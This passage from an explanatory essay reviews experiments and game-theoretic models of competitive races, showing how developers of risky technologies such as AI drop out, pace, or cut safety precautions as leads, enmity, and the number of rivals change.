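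### Programmers facing more rivals

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to get, because strong and weak competitors usually choose which contests to enter. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, avoided most of this problem by studying weekly programming contests run by the company TopCoder. In each contest, several hundred coders had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder assigned them at random to separate "rooms" of at most 20, and the top two in each room won cash, 110 dollars on average. A room's exact size depended mainly on the remainder when the company divided the turnout into rooms, so it was practically random.

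Boudreau and colleagues had data on 2,775 coders in 755 such contests between 2005 and 2007, including a skill rating for each coder based on past results. They estimated how a coder's score changed when the room had 19 people instead of 17. The least skilled coders scored the same, those of middling skill scored lower, and the very best scored higher. Only about 5 percent of the observations were in the range where extra rivals helped, which explains why earlier research, which looked at averages, had found that more competitors lower performance.

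A contest theory in which each person knows only their own ability predicts this pattern. The weakest coders had almost no chance even before rivals were added, so they had little effort to cut. Coders in the middle were already competing against many people like themselves, and each new rival lowered their chance of a prize. The best coders had expected to win comfortably. With more rivals, their strongest opponent was likely to be better, and they had enough to gain from winning to make extra effort worthwhile. In the raffle among equals, by contrast, an additional racer makes every racer spend less.

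Boudreau and colleagues fitted a model to the data and used it to simulate an increase in room size from 14 to 25 coders. In the simulation, the average score fell by 41 points from roughly 270, while the top score rose by 386. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the real rooms held only 15 to 20 people and few coders were good enough to inform the estimate for the top score.

The coders who did worse still competed, and the study measured their scores, not their effort, so it is at most evidence of partial withdrawal. They may have stayed partly because the contests offered more than cash. Employers used the skill ratings to find talent, and coders cared about their standing among their peers. The fitted model implied that coders would score 138 points even with no reward for rank, and that they valued finishing tenth, although only the first two places paid money. Likewise, a firm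 that learns something or gains customers from a losing effort has a reason to continue even when it has almost no chance of winning the main prize.

TopCoder separates coders into divisions by skill, so coders just above the cutoff meet much stronger opponents than those just below it, although the two groups are almost equally skilled. *Motives, Gender, and Experience* used this difference to study 1,677 coders in 38 single-round matches, and confirmed that contestants reduce their effort against opponents of much higher ability.

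In *Creativity under Fire* (2020), Daniel Gross found a similar pattern in contests where designers submitted logos to a commercial sponsor. Some competition led designers to try new ideas instead of adjusting their earlier designs, but heavy competition led them to stop submitting. The study is useful because it separates how hard people work from how boldly they work.

### Runners who stopped

The prize itself can make competitors quit. Fershtman and Gneezy (2011), in *The Tradeoff Between Performance and Quitting in High Power Tournaments*, had tenth-grade boys at four schools near Tel Aviv run 60 metres twice during a physical education class. Each boy first ran alone. In the second run, nearly all the boys competed in pairs for no prize, pens worth about two dollars, or a little over ten dollars. Some pairs ran side by side. In others, the boys ran separately over the same track and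 learned who had won only afterwards.

All 126 boys who could win the larger prize ran, while 11 of the 304 who were offered the pens or nothing declined to take part before the race started. This agrees with the entry-cost example, in which a larger prize draws competitors in.

Once the boys were running, the effect reversed. When pairs ran side by side for the large prize, the losing runner stopped partway in 11 of 29 races. When they ran for the pens or no prize, that happened in only 2 of 118 races. None of the 68 boys who ran separately for the large prize stopped. They could not see whether they were behind, much like racers in a one-round contest. Competitors can learn that they are behind and quit only in races that unfold over time.

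Six of the boys who quit had been paired with a runner of similar speed, and three of those six had been faster than their rival in the first run, so slowness alone does not explain why boys quit. Fershtman and Gneezy suggest that stopping carries a stigma, which usually keeps a losing runner going. A larger prize makes both boys run faster, so finishing becomes more exhausting for the one who is losing, and at some point the stigma is no longer enough to keep him running. In their model of this idea, a racer two stages behind never quits when the prize is small. With intermediate prizes, there are equilibria with and without quitting, and with large prizes, every equilibrium includes quitting. Paying the loser a small amount for finishing prevents quitting, but both racers then go more slowly from the start. In one of their calculations, a consolation payment worth 5 percent of the main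 prize was enough to prevent quitting, and it lowered the racers' speed by about 12 percent.

The remaining runner does not seem to have pushed harder after a rival gave up. Winners of large-prize races improved on their first time by an average of 0.22 seconds when the rival finished and only 0.05 seconds when the rival quit. With 29 races the difference could be chance, but the theory of a widening gap predicts it. The large prize did make winners faster in races that both boys finished. Among boys of similar speed running side by side, winners improved by 0.36 seconds for the large prize and 0.14 for the pens, though this evidence is also only suggestive.

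### Spending too much, and staying too long

Players in these experiments most often depart from theory by overspending. Boudreau and colleagues note that in most experiments with all-pay auctions, the players together spend far more than the prize is worth, though the excess is usually smaller or absent when there are only two bidders. Roman Sheremeta, in a short review of contest experiments, finds that despite overspending, most predictions about the direction of change hold, including the discouragement effect, in which people try less hard in an uneven contest. Contest models therefore seem to predict who will back off more reliably than how much the others will spend.

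Overspending also changes who drops out. In the raffle with an entry cost of 5, if three of the four racers get carried away and spend 25 each instead of 18.75, a careful fourth racer would do best to spend about 12. That would bring an expected profit of less than 2 before the entry cost, so the careful racer leaves. The careless racers stay, although they would have been better off spending less. If a race drives out its most careful competitors, that is worrying where safety is at stake, but this effect is inferred from the arithmetic, and none of these studies tested it.

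Firms differ from experimental subjects in ways that could make them quit earlier or later. A subject who overspends in a laboratory earns less, whereas a firm that keeps overspending runs out of money unless investors supply more. Firms also have time to calculate and far more than a hundred dollars at stake. But their leaders may be just as reluctant as a tenth-grader to be seen giving up. In Fershtman and Gneezy's model, raising the penalty for quitting from 1 to 1.5 nearly doubles the largest prize at which both racers can be expected to keep going to the end.

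That last result probably matters most for states. Dafoe mentions honour and regime survival as reasons not to back down, and these work like a very large penalty for quitting. Many states also cannot quit safely, like Japan once the American steamships had arrived, and this can keep them in a race even when competing is a heavy burden. In the experiments, by contrast, a boy who stopped running faced only some embarrassment, and a coder who gave up on a hard problem was in no danger from whoever solved it.

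The runners and coders also had nothing like testing to give up. They could only try harder or less hard, so their behaviour is evidence about dropping out and effort, but not about whether the ones who tried harder would also have cut back on safety.

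## How leads and lags change behaviour as a race goes on

The boys who stopped running near Tel Aviv could see that they were losing. Most technology races also last long enough for racers to find out who is ahead and adjust their behaviour. A laggard that foresees how the leader will behave later may quit almost as soon as the race begins.

### Why a small lead can be enough

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that a head start, however small, can drive a rival out of the race, even when the discovery depends on chance. In their model, the longer a firm has spent on research, the more likely it is to make a discovery, and the race is profitable for one firm but not for two.

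Suppose that two firms, Alder and Birch, can each pay 4 a month to pursue an invention worth 100. The first ten months are only preparation, and after that a firm has about a 10 percent chance of success each month. A firm with no rival would expect a profit of 20. Alder starts one month before Birch. If both stayed to the end, Birch would have a 45 percent chance of winning, but both would expect to lose money.

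After two months, Alder has eight months of preparation left, which will cost 32. The phase after that is worth about 33 to Alder even if Birch never quits, so from then on Alder will stay whatever Birch does. Birch still has nine months of preparation left and would expect to lose about 9 by carrying on, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so Alder has no reason to drop out, and Birch never enters because it would gain nothing by paying for even one month. A head start of a single day would have had the same effect.

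The argument assumes that quitting is final. It also holds only if firms can see each other's progress and cannot commit themselves in advance. If Birch could commit to racing no matter what, Alder might quit instead.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found something similar in a race to a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Once the laggard has dropped out, the leader can spend as much on testing as it would have spent alone.

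### What keeps a laggard in the race

Laggards in real races often carry on. Fudenberg and colleagues explain this by leapfrogging, where a laggard can jump ahead and become the favourite. A good chance of winning is not enough by itself to keep a laggard in the race, since Birch dropped out despite a 45 percent chance. Birch could have won by luck, but it could never have become the favourite while Alder kept going.

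The outcome changes if each firm needs a preliminary breakthrough instead of ten months of preparation. Each has about a 10 percent chance of making the breakthrough in any month, so it still needs ten months on average. But a month of unsuccessful searching leaves Alder no closer than Birch, so both firms search, since either could succeed first. When one does, the other quits because it would lose 5 on average by continuing. The successful firm is then alone in the race, which is worth 60 to it. At the start, each firm expects to make 10.

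So the race still ends with one firm driving the other out, but only after both have competed for a while, and the firm that started later may be the one that stays. If experience also helps in the first stage, the laggard may quit at once, search for a limited time or keep searching, depending on the values assumed. A delay in seeing a rival's progress can also keep a laggard in the race, because it may catch up before the leader responds.

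### Effort when the racers are level

In the examples so far, Alder and Birch could choose only whether to race. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models racers who choose how hard to work and whose progress depends partly on luck. In its main model, the leader works harder than the laggard, and effort rises as the gap between them shrinks.

A series of raffles shows why. In each round, Alder and Birch choose how much to spend, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spent in that round. The first to get two rounds ahead wins a prize of 100.

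| Position before the round | Spending in the round | Chance of winning the round |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 18 | 50% |
| One round ahead | 12 | 81% |
| One round behind | 3 | 19% |

The laggard spends so little because winning the round would only bring it level, and being level is worth just 19, since level racers spend heavily against each other and either may soon be behind. The leader has far more at stake, because it gets 100 if it wins the round and drops back to level if it loses. It spends less than a level racer only because the laggard spends so little. A racer that gets one round ahead goes on to win the prize nine times in ten.

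In a single round under the logistic function, a wide gap reduces the pressure on leader and laggard equally. A race with several steps can explain why leaders often keep pushing after laggards have eased off, even if both value the prize the same. The extra steps also make the race more wasteful. From a level start, the two racers together use up an average of 63 of the prize's value of 100, compared with 50 in a single raffle.

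Yet effort does not always peak when racers are level. Hörner's 2004 model, which Dafoe cited as a counterexample, describes an endless race in which firms advance one step at a time. Andrews (2016), in *Two Ways to the Top*, explains that a leader may work hard either to defend its lead or to discourage its rival, and that a moderate lead may give it no urgent reason to do either. But when the laggard is close to giving up, one more success could win the leader a long period of calm, so it may push hard even when it is far ahead. In races that end with the laggard giving up, Stafford and colleagues likewise expect effort and corner-cutting to be greatest around that point, but they did not model such a race.

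In Andrews's model, firms that have only the standard method of research put in the most effort when they are nearly level. With that method, a laggard can overtake the leader with a single success, and its research gets more expensive the further it falls behind. Whether effort peaks when firms are nearly level therefore depends on whether the technology requires a laggard to retrace the leader's steps or lets it skip them.

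### Learning that the project is too hard

A racer can also drop out because of what it learns about the project, regardless of who is ahead. Suppose a firm starts out 80 percent sure that an invention is possible. If it is possible, each month of research has about a 10 percent chance of producing it. A month of research costs 4 and the invention is worth 100, so research is worth its cost as long as the firm is at least 40 percent sure.

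Every month without success makes the firm less confident of success. Working alone, it would give up after about 18 months. Two firms that can see each other's failures would both give up after nine months, because each learns from the other's failures as well as its own. If the prize were 200, the two firms would give up after about 14 months.

Exits of this kind ease the pressure on everyone at about the same time. But when a laggard quits only because it is behind, the leader still has a project worth pursuing.

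### Trying a riskier method

A laggard may still believe in the goal but find that the standard method is no longer worthwhile. In Andrews's model, this method costs a laggard more the further behind it falls, because the laggard must first acquire the leader's knowledge and skills. An unconventional method is less likely to succeed, but its cost does not depend on the gap. Success with either method puts the laggard in front.

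If the unconventional method is 40 percent as productive per unit of effort, the laggard will switch to it only after standard research has become more than two and a half times as expensive. After the switch, the laggard's effort no longer depends on the size of the lead, so the leader can't discourage it by pulling further ahead.

In Andrews's simulations, making the unconventional method cheaper raises the laggard's effort when the gap is wide, but it also lowers both firms' effort when the gap is narrow. Falling far behind becomes less bad for the laggard, and a big lead is worth less to the leader, so both have less reason to compete for a small lead.

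Andrews's example is the search for materials that superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) at higher temperatures. In the mid-1980s, most specialists expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Bednorz and Müller, two scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, were not experts in those compounds, and learning the field would have taken a lot of time and money. They instead tried a family of oxides called perovskites and found one that superconducted at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record. Because this is a famous success, it is weak evidence of how often such gambles work.

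Nobody else suffers when an unconventional method of this sort fails. A laggard's gamble matters more to others when the technology itself is dangerous.

### When a laggard deploys too early

Stafford and colleagues model two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance through three levels. At the top level the technology is safe, and a state that gets there first is sure to win. Before that, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the other state loses an amount equal to its enmity, which lies between 0 and 1.

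In one numerical case, deploying the most powerful version available carries an 11 percent risk of disaster on each attempt, while deploying a version one level lower cuts the risk to 1 percent. Suppose also that an attempt with the basic version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, in either victory or disaster.

The laggard can build nothing better than the basic version, so it faces the 11 percent risk. If it is otherwise certain to lose, an attempt gives it a 14 percent chance of avoiding defeat. The attempt is worthwhile if 0.14 times the laggard's enmity is more than 0.11, which means its enmity must be above about 0.79.

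If the laggard catches up, it can deploy something equally capable at a risk of only 1 percent. But it has less to gain by acting now, because it would win half the time by waiting. An attempt now is worthwhile if 0.14 times half the laggard's enmity is more than 0.01, so an enmity of about 0.14 is enough.

| Enmity | Laggard while behind | Both racers once level | More dangerous position |
|---|---|---|---|
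| Below 0.14 | Waits | Wait | Neither |
| 0.14 to about 0.79 | Waits | Deploy at 1 percent risk | Level |
| Above about 0.79 | Deploys at 11 percent risk | Deploy at 1 percent risk | One racer behind |

A laggard that catches up therefore makes the race more dangerous if the rivals are moderately hostile, but safer if they are bitter enemies, because a desperate laggard no longer has to rely on technology it barely understands. If the laggard is reckless, the leader may add to the danger by deploying its own technology early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

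The upper cutoff is approximate because it is calculated as if the laggard were certain to lose. It is also very high in this case. To reach it, the laggard must see losing safely as about four-fifths as bad as a shared catastrophe. A more effective basic version would lower the cutoff, but if the basic version is poor enough, the laggard waits however much it hates its rival. Stafford and colleagues also found the reversal in models with more than two racers and in models where a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

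### An experiment with a faster, riskier option

The last of those versions resembles the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where the risk fell only on the person who took it. Participants recruited online competed in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each participant chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied participants split the prize.

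A participant who won or tied could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

A lead of half a step was enough to win the race. In a nine-round game with the 90 percent maximum risk of a setback, a participant whose rival always chose Safe could win the prize with a single Unsafe choice and only a 10 percent chance of a setback. This was worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout and sharing the prize. But if both participants chose Unsafe every time, each could expect only about 7 units.

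The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. After seeing the first results, the researchers added a group with a 10 percent maximum, and participants in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

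The clearest pattern was that a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after a rival had chosen it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The effect of falling behind is much less certain. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant in a model that leaves out participants' first choices (p = 0.113), and in simpler models the estimated effect is small and in the opposite direction.

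The effect of being behind or ahead is also hard to separate from character, because people fell behind by choosing Safe more often than their rivals. Cautious people would tend to be behind and reckless people ahead, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. The experiment is therefore not strong evidence for or against such an effect. It also could not show whether people who are behind prefer gambling to quitting, because quitting saved them nothing.

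### Whether a shared disaster restrains the racers

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that when a mistake could ruin all the racers, the size of the disaster makes no difference to when they deploy, even though one might expect the danger to make them hold back.

Suppose artificial general intelligence costs 10 to deploy and has an even chance of causing a disaster that costs each racer 200. If there is no disaster, it is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other racer. The first to deploy expects to lose 60 (half of 100, minus half of 200, minus 10) and the other expects to lose 100, so going first is better by 40. If the disaster cost each racer 400, the expected losses would be 160 and 200, and going first would still be better by 40, because the disaster costs both racers the same amount.

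With the disaster at its original size, deploying first is better than following whenever the technology is worth more than 20, but it is profitable in itself only above 220. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the size of the disaster raises the upper limit to 420 and leaves the lower one at 20.

A racer has even more reason to hurry if it thinks it is the safer developer. If it believes that its own deployment has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, then going first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 20, twice the cost of deploying, so the racer would want to go first even if the technology were worthless. A larger potential disaster makes such a racer more eager to deploy.

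This argument assumes that the rival will deploy. If neither racer deployed, both would get 0, which is far better than losing 60. Tan justifies the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is the default. The argument therefore explains why a racer that cannot influence its rival would ignore the danger, but it does not show that racers who can respond to each other must do the same.

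In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different result by letting firms respond to each other. Two firms keep developing a technology until they choose to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Suppose one more month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2 percent if its rival stood still. Once the chance of disaster in that month reaches 2 percent, a firm whose rival has stopped will want to stop too. Either firm can then stop and count on the other to follow, so in any equilibrium, neither firm develops the technology beyond that point. This works because each firm immediately sees when the other stops and trusts it to act rationally.

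A leader has a harder choice if stopping is temporary. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to slow down and speed up again. A firm that is pacing develops only as fast as safety research advances, and it faces no risk of disaster as long as it stays level with that research. Firms decide whether to pace or race by weighing the risk from racing against the profit growth they would give up by pacing.

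In one example, a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's development lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms pace instead of racing, each firm's profit growth falls by 0.5. If only one firm paces, its profit growth falls by 1.

When the risk from racing, averaged in a suitable way over time, is below 0.5, the firms race, because even pacing together would lose them more than they gained. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. In the moderate range between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing together, but neither wants to pace alone, so racing and pacing are both equilibria.

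Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the laggard will slow down once it draws level, the leader does best to slow down and wait for it. If the laggard will keep racing regardless, waiting earns the leader about 1.5 percent less than racing on, which is enough to keep it racing.

The laggard runs at full speed in both situations, partly because a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait. Unlike Birch, it never becomes discouraged, since development is free in this model. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for longer. And if the technology is already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing even against a rival that would have paced, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to disaster in the meantime.

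## How close rivals cut safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose only how fast to develop, and the danger follows from their speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance builds the first powerful AI.

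The winner's safety is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chooses a safety of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to every team, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 minus the loser's enmity. The disaster need not end humanity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that an accident leading to a complete ban on the technology would also harm all developers equally.

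Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, where being completely safe lowers a team's performance by 1. A team that leads by 1 in capability can therefore take every precaution and still match a rival that takes none.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by using the logistic function, so that luck also affects who wins. As decisiveness (m) grows without limit, their model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

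### How much safety a racer gives up

Take two racers that know each other's capabilities. One has safety s and wins with probability p. Its rival has safety s_r, and both have enmity η. The first racer's expected value is

p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − η) × s_r.

Suppose it cuts its safety by a small amount. It would have won with probability p anyway, and those victories are now less safe, so the cut costs it p for each unit of safety. In return, its chance of winning rises by m p(1 − p) per unit, the slope of the logistic curve. Each bit of extra chance replaces a rival's victory, worth (1 − η) × s_r, with its own, worth s. The racer stops cutting when the cost equals the gain, which happens at

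s = (1 − η) × s_r + 1/(m(1 − p)),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

When the racers are equal, p is one half and both choose the same safety, so the formula becomes s = 2/(mη), again with a maximum of 1. If the enmity η is 1, they choose full safety at m = 2, and the chance of disaster is 0. At m = 4 they choose a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and at m = 10 they choose only 0.2 and it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity doubles their safety, up to the maximum.

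When m = 10, two completely safe racers would each have a 50 percent chance of a safe victory. If one cut its safety to 0.9, it would win 73 percent of the time, and its chance of a safe victory would rise to 66 percent. The other racer has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.2, where each has a 10 percent chance of a safe victory. They stop there because a racer that then cut its safety to 0.1 would lower its chance of a safe victory to about 7 percent.

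A racer can also lead its rival to be safer by committing to more safety itself. If one of these two racers could commit to a safety of 0.5, the other's best response would be to raise its own safety from 0.2 to about 0.39, because it could then win three times in four without cutting safety so far. The chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 58 percent. The racer that made the commitment would gain too, as its chance of a safe victory would rise from 10 to nearly 13 percent. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a similar result in the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, where a firm that credibly commits to caution can sometimes leave all the firms better off. The commitment has to be credible because, once the rival has responded, the careful racer would gain by cutting its safety again.

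The size of the disaster affects how much safety racers choose in this model, although Tan concluded that it doesn't affect when they deploy. Enmity measures how bad it is to lose to a safe rival compared with suffering a disaster, so a worse disaster means lower enmity. Suppose that losing safely is 100 worse than winning and that a disaster is 100 worse than losing safely. Enmity is then 0.5, and two equal racers at m = 10 choose a safety of 0.4. If the disaster is 300 worse than losing safely, enmity is 0.25 and they choose 0.8. The results differ because each racer in this model controls how dangerous its own victory would be, whereas in Tan's main case the technology is equally dangerous whoever deploys it, so going second protects nobody.

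### When one racer is ahead

If the better performer always wins, the leader's choice of safety level depends on when the laggard would try to overtake. To draw level, the laggard must cut its safety to the leader's safety minus the capability gap. Winning at that reduced safety level is worth an amount equal to that level to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η) times the leader's safety, where η is the enmity between them. The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal, which happens when its safety is gap/η. If the gap is at least as large as η, the leader can be completely safe.

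With a gap of 0.2, for example, the leader's safety is 0.2 when enmity is 1 and 0.5 when enmity is 0.4. With no gap, both racers choose zero safety and disaster is certain.

Luck sometimes lets the laggard win, so its choice matters too. The table uses the logistic version with m = 10 and an enmity of 1.

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
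|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.28 | 70% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 72% |
| 0.51 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 57.5% |
| 1.11 | 90% | 1 | 0.11 | 9% |

As the gap widens, the laggard becomes more reckless, but the race gets safer overall because the leader gives up part of its lead for safety and wins more often. At a gap of 1.11, all the remaining danger comes from the one race in ten that the laggard wins.

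This looks inconsistent with the earlier finding that a distant laggard faces a flat curve and so has little reason to shift resources into winning. The difference lies in what the laggard gives up. In the earlier example, a unit of testing was worth 50 to a racer whether it won or lost. Here, a racer's safety is worth something only if it wins. When its chance of winning is tiny, cutting safety gains it very little, but it also costs very little. The chance of winning cancels out of the comparison, and the laggard keeps cutting until its safety is close to 1/m, which is 0.1 in this example. **Being far behind does not by itself make a racer careful.**

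A laggard that can accept its rival's safe victory can instead become more careful when it falls behind. With enmity of 0.5, equal racers at m = 10 each choose a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. At a gap of about 0.39, the leader raises its safety to 0.75 and the laggard to 0.5, so the chance of disaster falls to 30 percent. The laggard adds safety because a reckless victory would be more dangerous than losing to a fairly safe leader. Stafford and colleagues also found that whether a laggard holds back or gambles depends on hostility.

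More luck can make an uneven race either safer or more dangerous. With a gap of 0.51 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is about 47 percent at m = 5, 57.5 percent at m = 10 and 49 percent when the better performer always wins. Raising m from 5 to 10, which reduces the role of luck, makes both racers cut safety. Raising it further hardly changes the leader's safety but removes the chance that the reckless laggard wins.

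Neither racer can leave in these models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager acknowledge that their paper takes entry and budgets as given, and suggest that a model with costs might explain why most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. Even a small cost could have a large effect. At the gap of 0.51, the laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 12.5 percent chance that its victory is safe, so staying in the race is worth only 0.025 to it. If taking part costs more than that, it does best to quit. The leader then has no rival and can be completely safe.

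With enmity of 0.5, the laggard might quit even if racing were free, because staying at a gap of 0.39 is worth 0.4 to it, while quitting would be worth 0.5 if the leader responded by taking full precautions. The leader would have to see that the laggard had quit and believe that it would not come back, which is hard to achieve between two states developing a weapon. If staying cost nothing and the laggard had no tolerance for its rival's victory, it would have no reason to leave.

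### When more racers join

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and an upper limit equally likely, and calculated the average chance of disaster. The table uses their formula for the case where teams know one another's capabilities.

| Capabilities and enmity | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1, enmity 1 | 67% | 83% | 91% |
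| Between 0 and 1, enmity 0.5 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Between 0 and 4, enmity 1 | 23% | 45% | 65% |

With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities lie between 0 and 1, the average gap between them is one third with two teams and one eleventh with ten. The last row is safer because capabilities differ more, so the leader usually has a larger lead to give up for safety. Adding teams can raise the danger, but it can also lower it when each team knows only its own capability.

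Adding racers also reduces safety when the gaps between them stay the same. Extending the logistic version to n equal racers gives a safety of n/(mη(n − 1)). At m = 10 and an enmity (η) of 1, each racer's safety falls from 0.2 with two racers to 0.15 with three and 0.11 with ten.

In the raffle, by contrast, each racer devoted less to speed as others joined, because testing kept its value even if the racer lost. A team in Armstrong's model loses from its own carelessness only if it wins. Going from two equal racers to ten lowers each one's chance of winning, p, from 0.5 to 0.1. This reduces the loss from a small cut in safety by 80 percent, but reduces the gain by only 64 percent, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Cutting safety therefore becomes more attractive, although each racer is less likely to win.

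Something similar probably explains why, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms put a larger share of their resources into speed as more firms enter. Speed increases even when the same total resources are split among more firms, so the result does not depend on newcomers adding resources. The chance of disaster once somebody achieves artificial general intelligence also rises. Giving each firm more resources makes the outcome safer until there are so many firms that achieving artificial general intelligence is a bad bet on average, and more dangerous beyond that point.

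*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players that each choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger in a ratio-form contest. But if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits all the players. The danger to everyone therefore depends on the most reckless player, whether or not that player would have won.

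In any pure-strategy equilibrium of this model, all the players choose equally strict restrictions. A player that is stricter than the most reckless one can relax its restrictions to that player's level without adding danger, and doing so improves its chance of winning. The player that values winning most then determines how strict the common level can be, because it is the first to gain by loosening its restrictions further. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, since a player that tightened its own alone would lose the contest without making anyone safer. If the contest is decisive enough, this is the only equilibrium, even when every player values victory far less than it fears the catastrophe. Polborn suggests that criminal gangs face the same problem when violence helps each gang against the others but too much of it would bring a government crackdown on them all.

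Polborn found that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two players. Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, risk rises in proportion to looseness, and decisiveness (r) is 30. The safest equilibrium for two players then has a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. For ten players, Polborn's formula gives 21 percent.

That second figure is too low, because the formula accounts only for very small changes. If nine players stayed at that level and the tenth loosened its restrictions by 5 percent, its chance of winning would jump from 10 to 32 percent, while the risk of catastrophe would rise by only about one percentage point. The tenth player would gain, so the ten were not in equilibrium. The lowest risk at which none of the ten would gain from a change of any size is about 34 percent. Extra players still reduce the danger in this example, but by much less than the formula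 implies.

Polborn's result differs from Armstrong's because, in Polborn's model, a careless player that would have lost anyway can still destroy itself along with everyone else. Adding players makes extra strength less useful but leaves dying just as bad, so each player holds back more. This holds only if losing is much better than dying. Polborn's result assumes that the prize is no larger than the harm from the catastrophe, which corresponds to an enmity of at most 0.5. With a larger prize, going from two players to three can make everyone more reckless.

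Gan's two results on the number of labs follow the same pattern. Adding a lab makes the others less restrained if all the labs share a fixed total danger, but not if each lab adds its own danger.

Which case fits AI depends partly on what happens to the losers' systems. If the first powerful system makes the others irrelevant, Armstrong's assumption is reasonable. But if several companies release comparable systems within months of one another, a careless company that finishes third can still cause a disaster. Adding more companies may then make each one somewhat more careful, if its leaders would much prefer losing to a catastrophe. The overall risk may still rise, as in Gan's calibrated cases, because more companies could make a mistake.

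### Whether safety really costs performance

Nearly all these results assume that more safety means less performance. A racer needs no encouragement to take precautions that also improve its product, so safety in these models is best understood as the precautions beyond these that reduce performance.

Even where the tradeoff is real, research can make it less severe, but whether that helps depends on how it does so. For example, the two equal racers at m = 10 with enmity of 1 each choose a safety of 0.2. If a new method gives both of them 0.1 of safety without slowing them down, each cuts the precautions that do slow it down from 0.2 to 0.1, so the whole improvement goes into speed. Both perform better, but neither gains on the other, and the chance of disaster is still 80 percent.

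A larger improvement does help. If the new method provides 0.3 of safety without hurting a racer's chances of winning, both racers drop every other precaution. That leaves their safety at 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls to 70 percent.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the same pattern in a more general model of the safety-performance tradeoff. Making an activity safer often leads people to take more risk, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, though usually not enough to cancel the benefit. Competition can cancel the benefit completely, unless companies already perform about as well as they practically can. Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good among the least careful companies, which have no more speed to gain by taking more risk.

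Reducing the performance lost per unit of safety has a different effect from adding safety with no loss of performance. If a new method halves that loss, the two racers double their safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and each still gives up 0.2 of performance. Whether competition will offset progress in safety research therefore depends on the kind of progress. Competition can more easily offset a technique that adds a fixed amount of protection than one that lets racers take every further precaution with less loss of performance.

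The tradeoff may also misdescribe how a developer decides. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that the model suits developers that are reasonable but in a hurry. Better capabilities give such a developer more room for safety, much as a lead does for Armstrong's teams. In other situations, a precaution's political feasibility matters more, and lost usefulness may account for less than half of that feasibility. A company might then refuse a precaution that barely reduces usefulness because a powerful manager dislikes it, or accept one that reduces usefulness a lot because the public demands it. An observer could infer little about the slope of the win probability from either decision.

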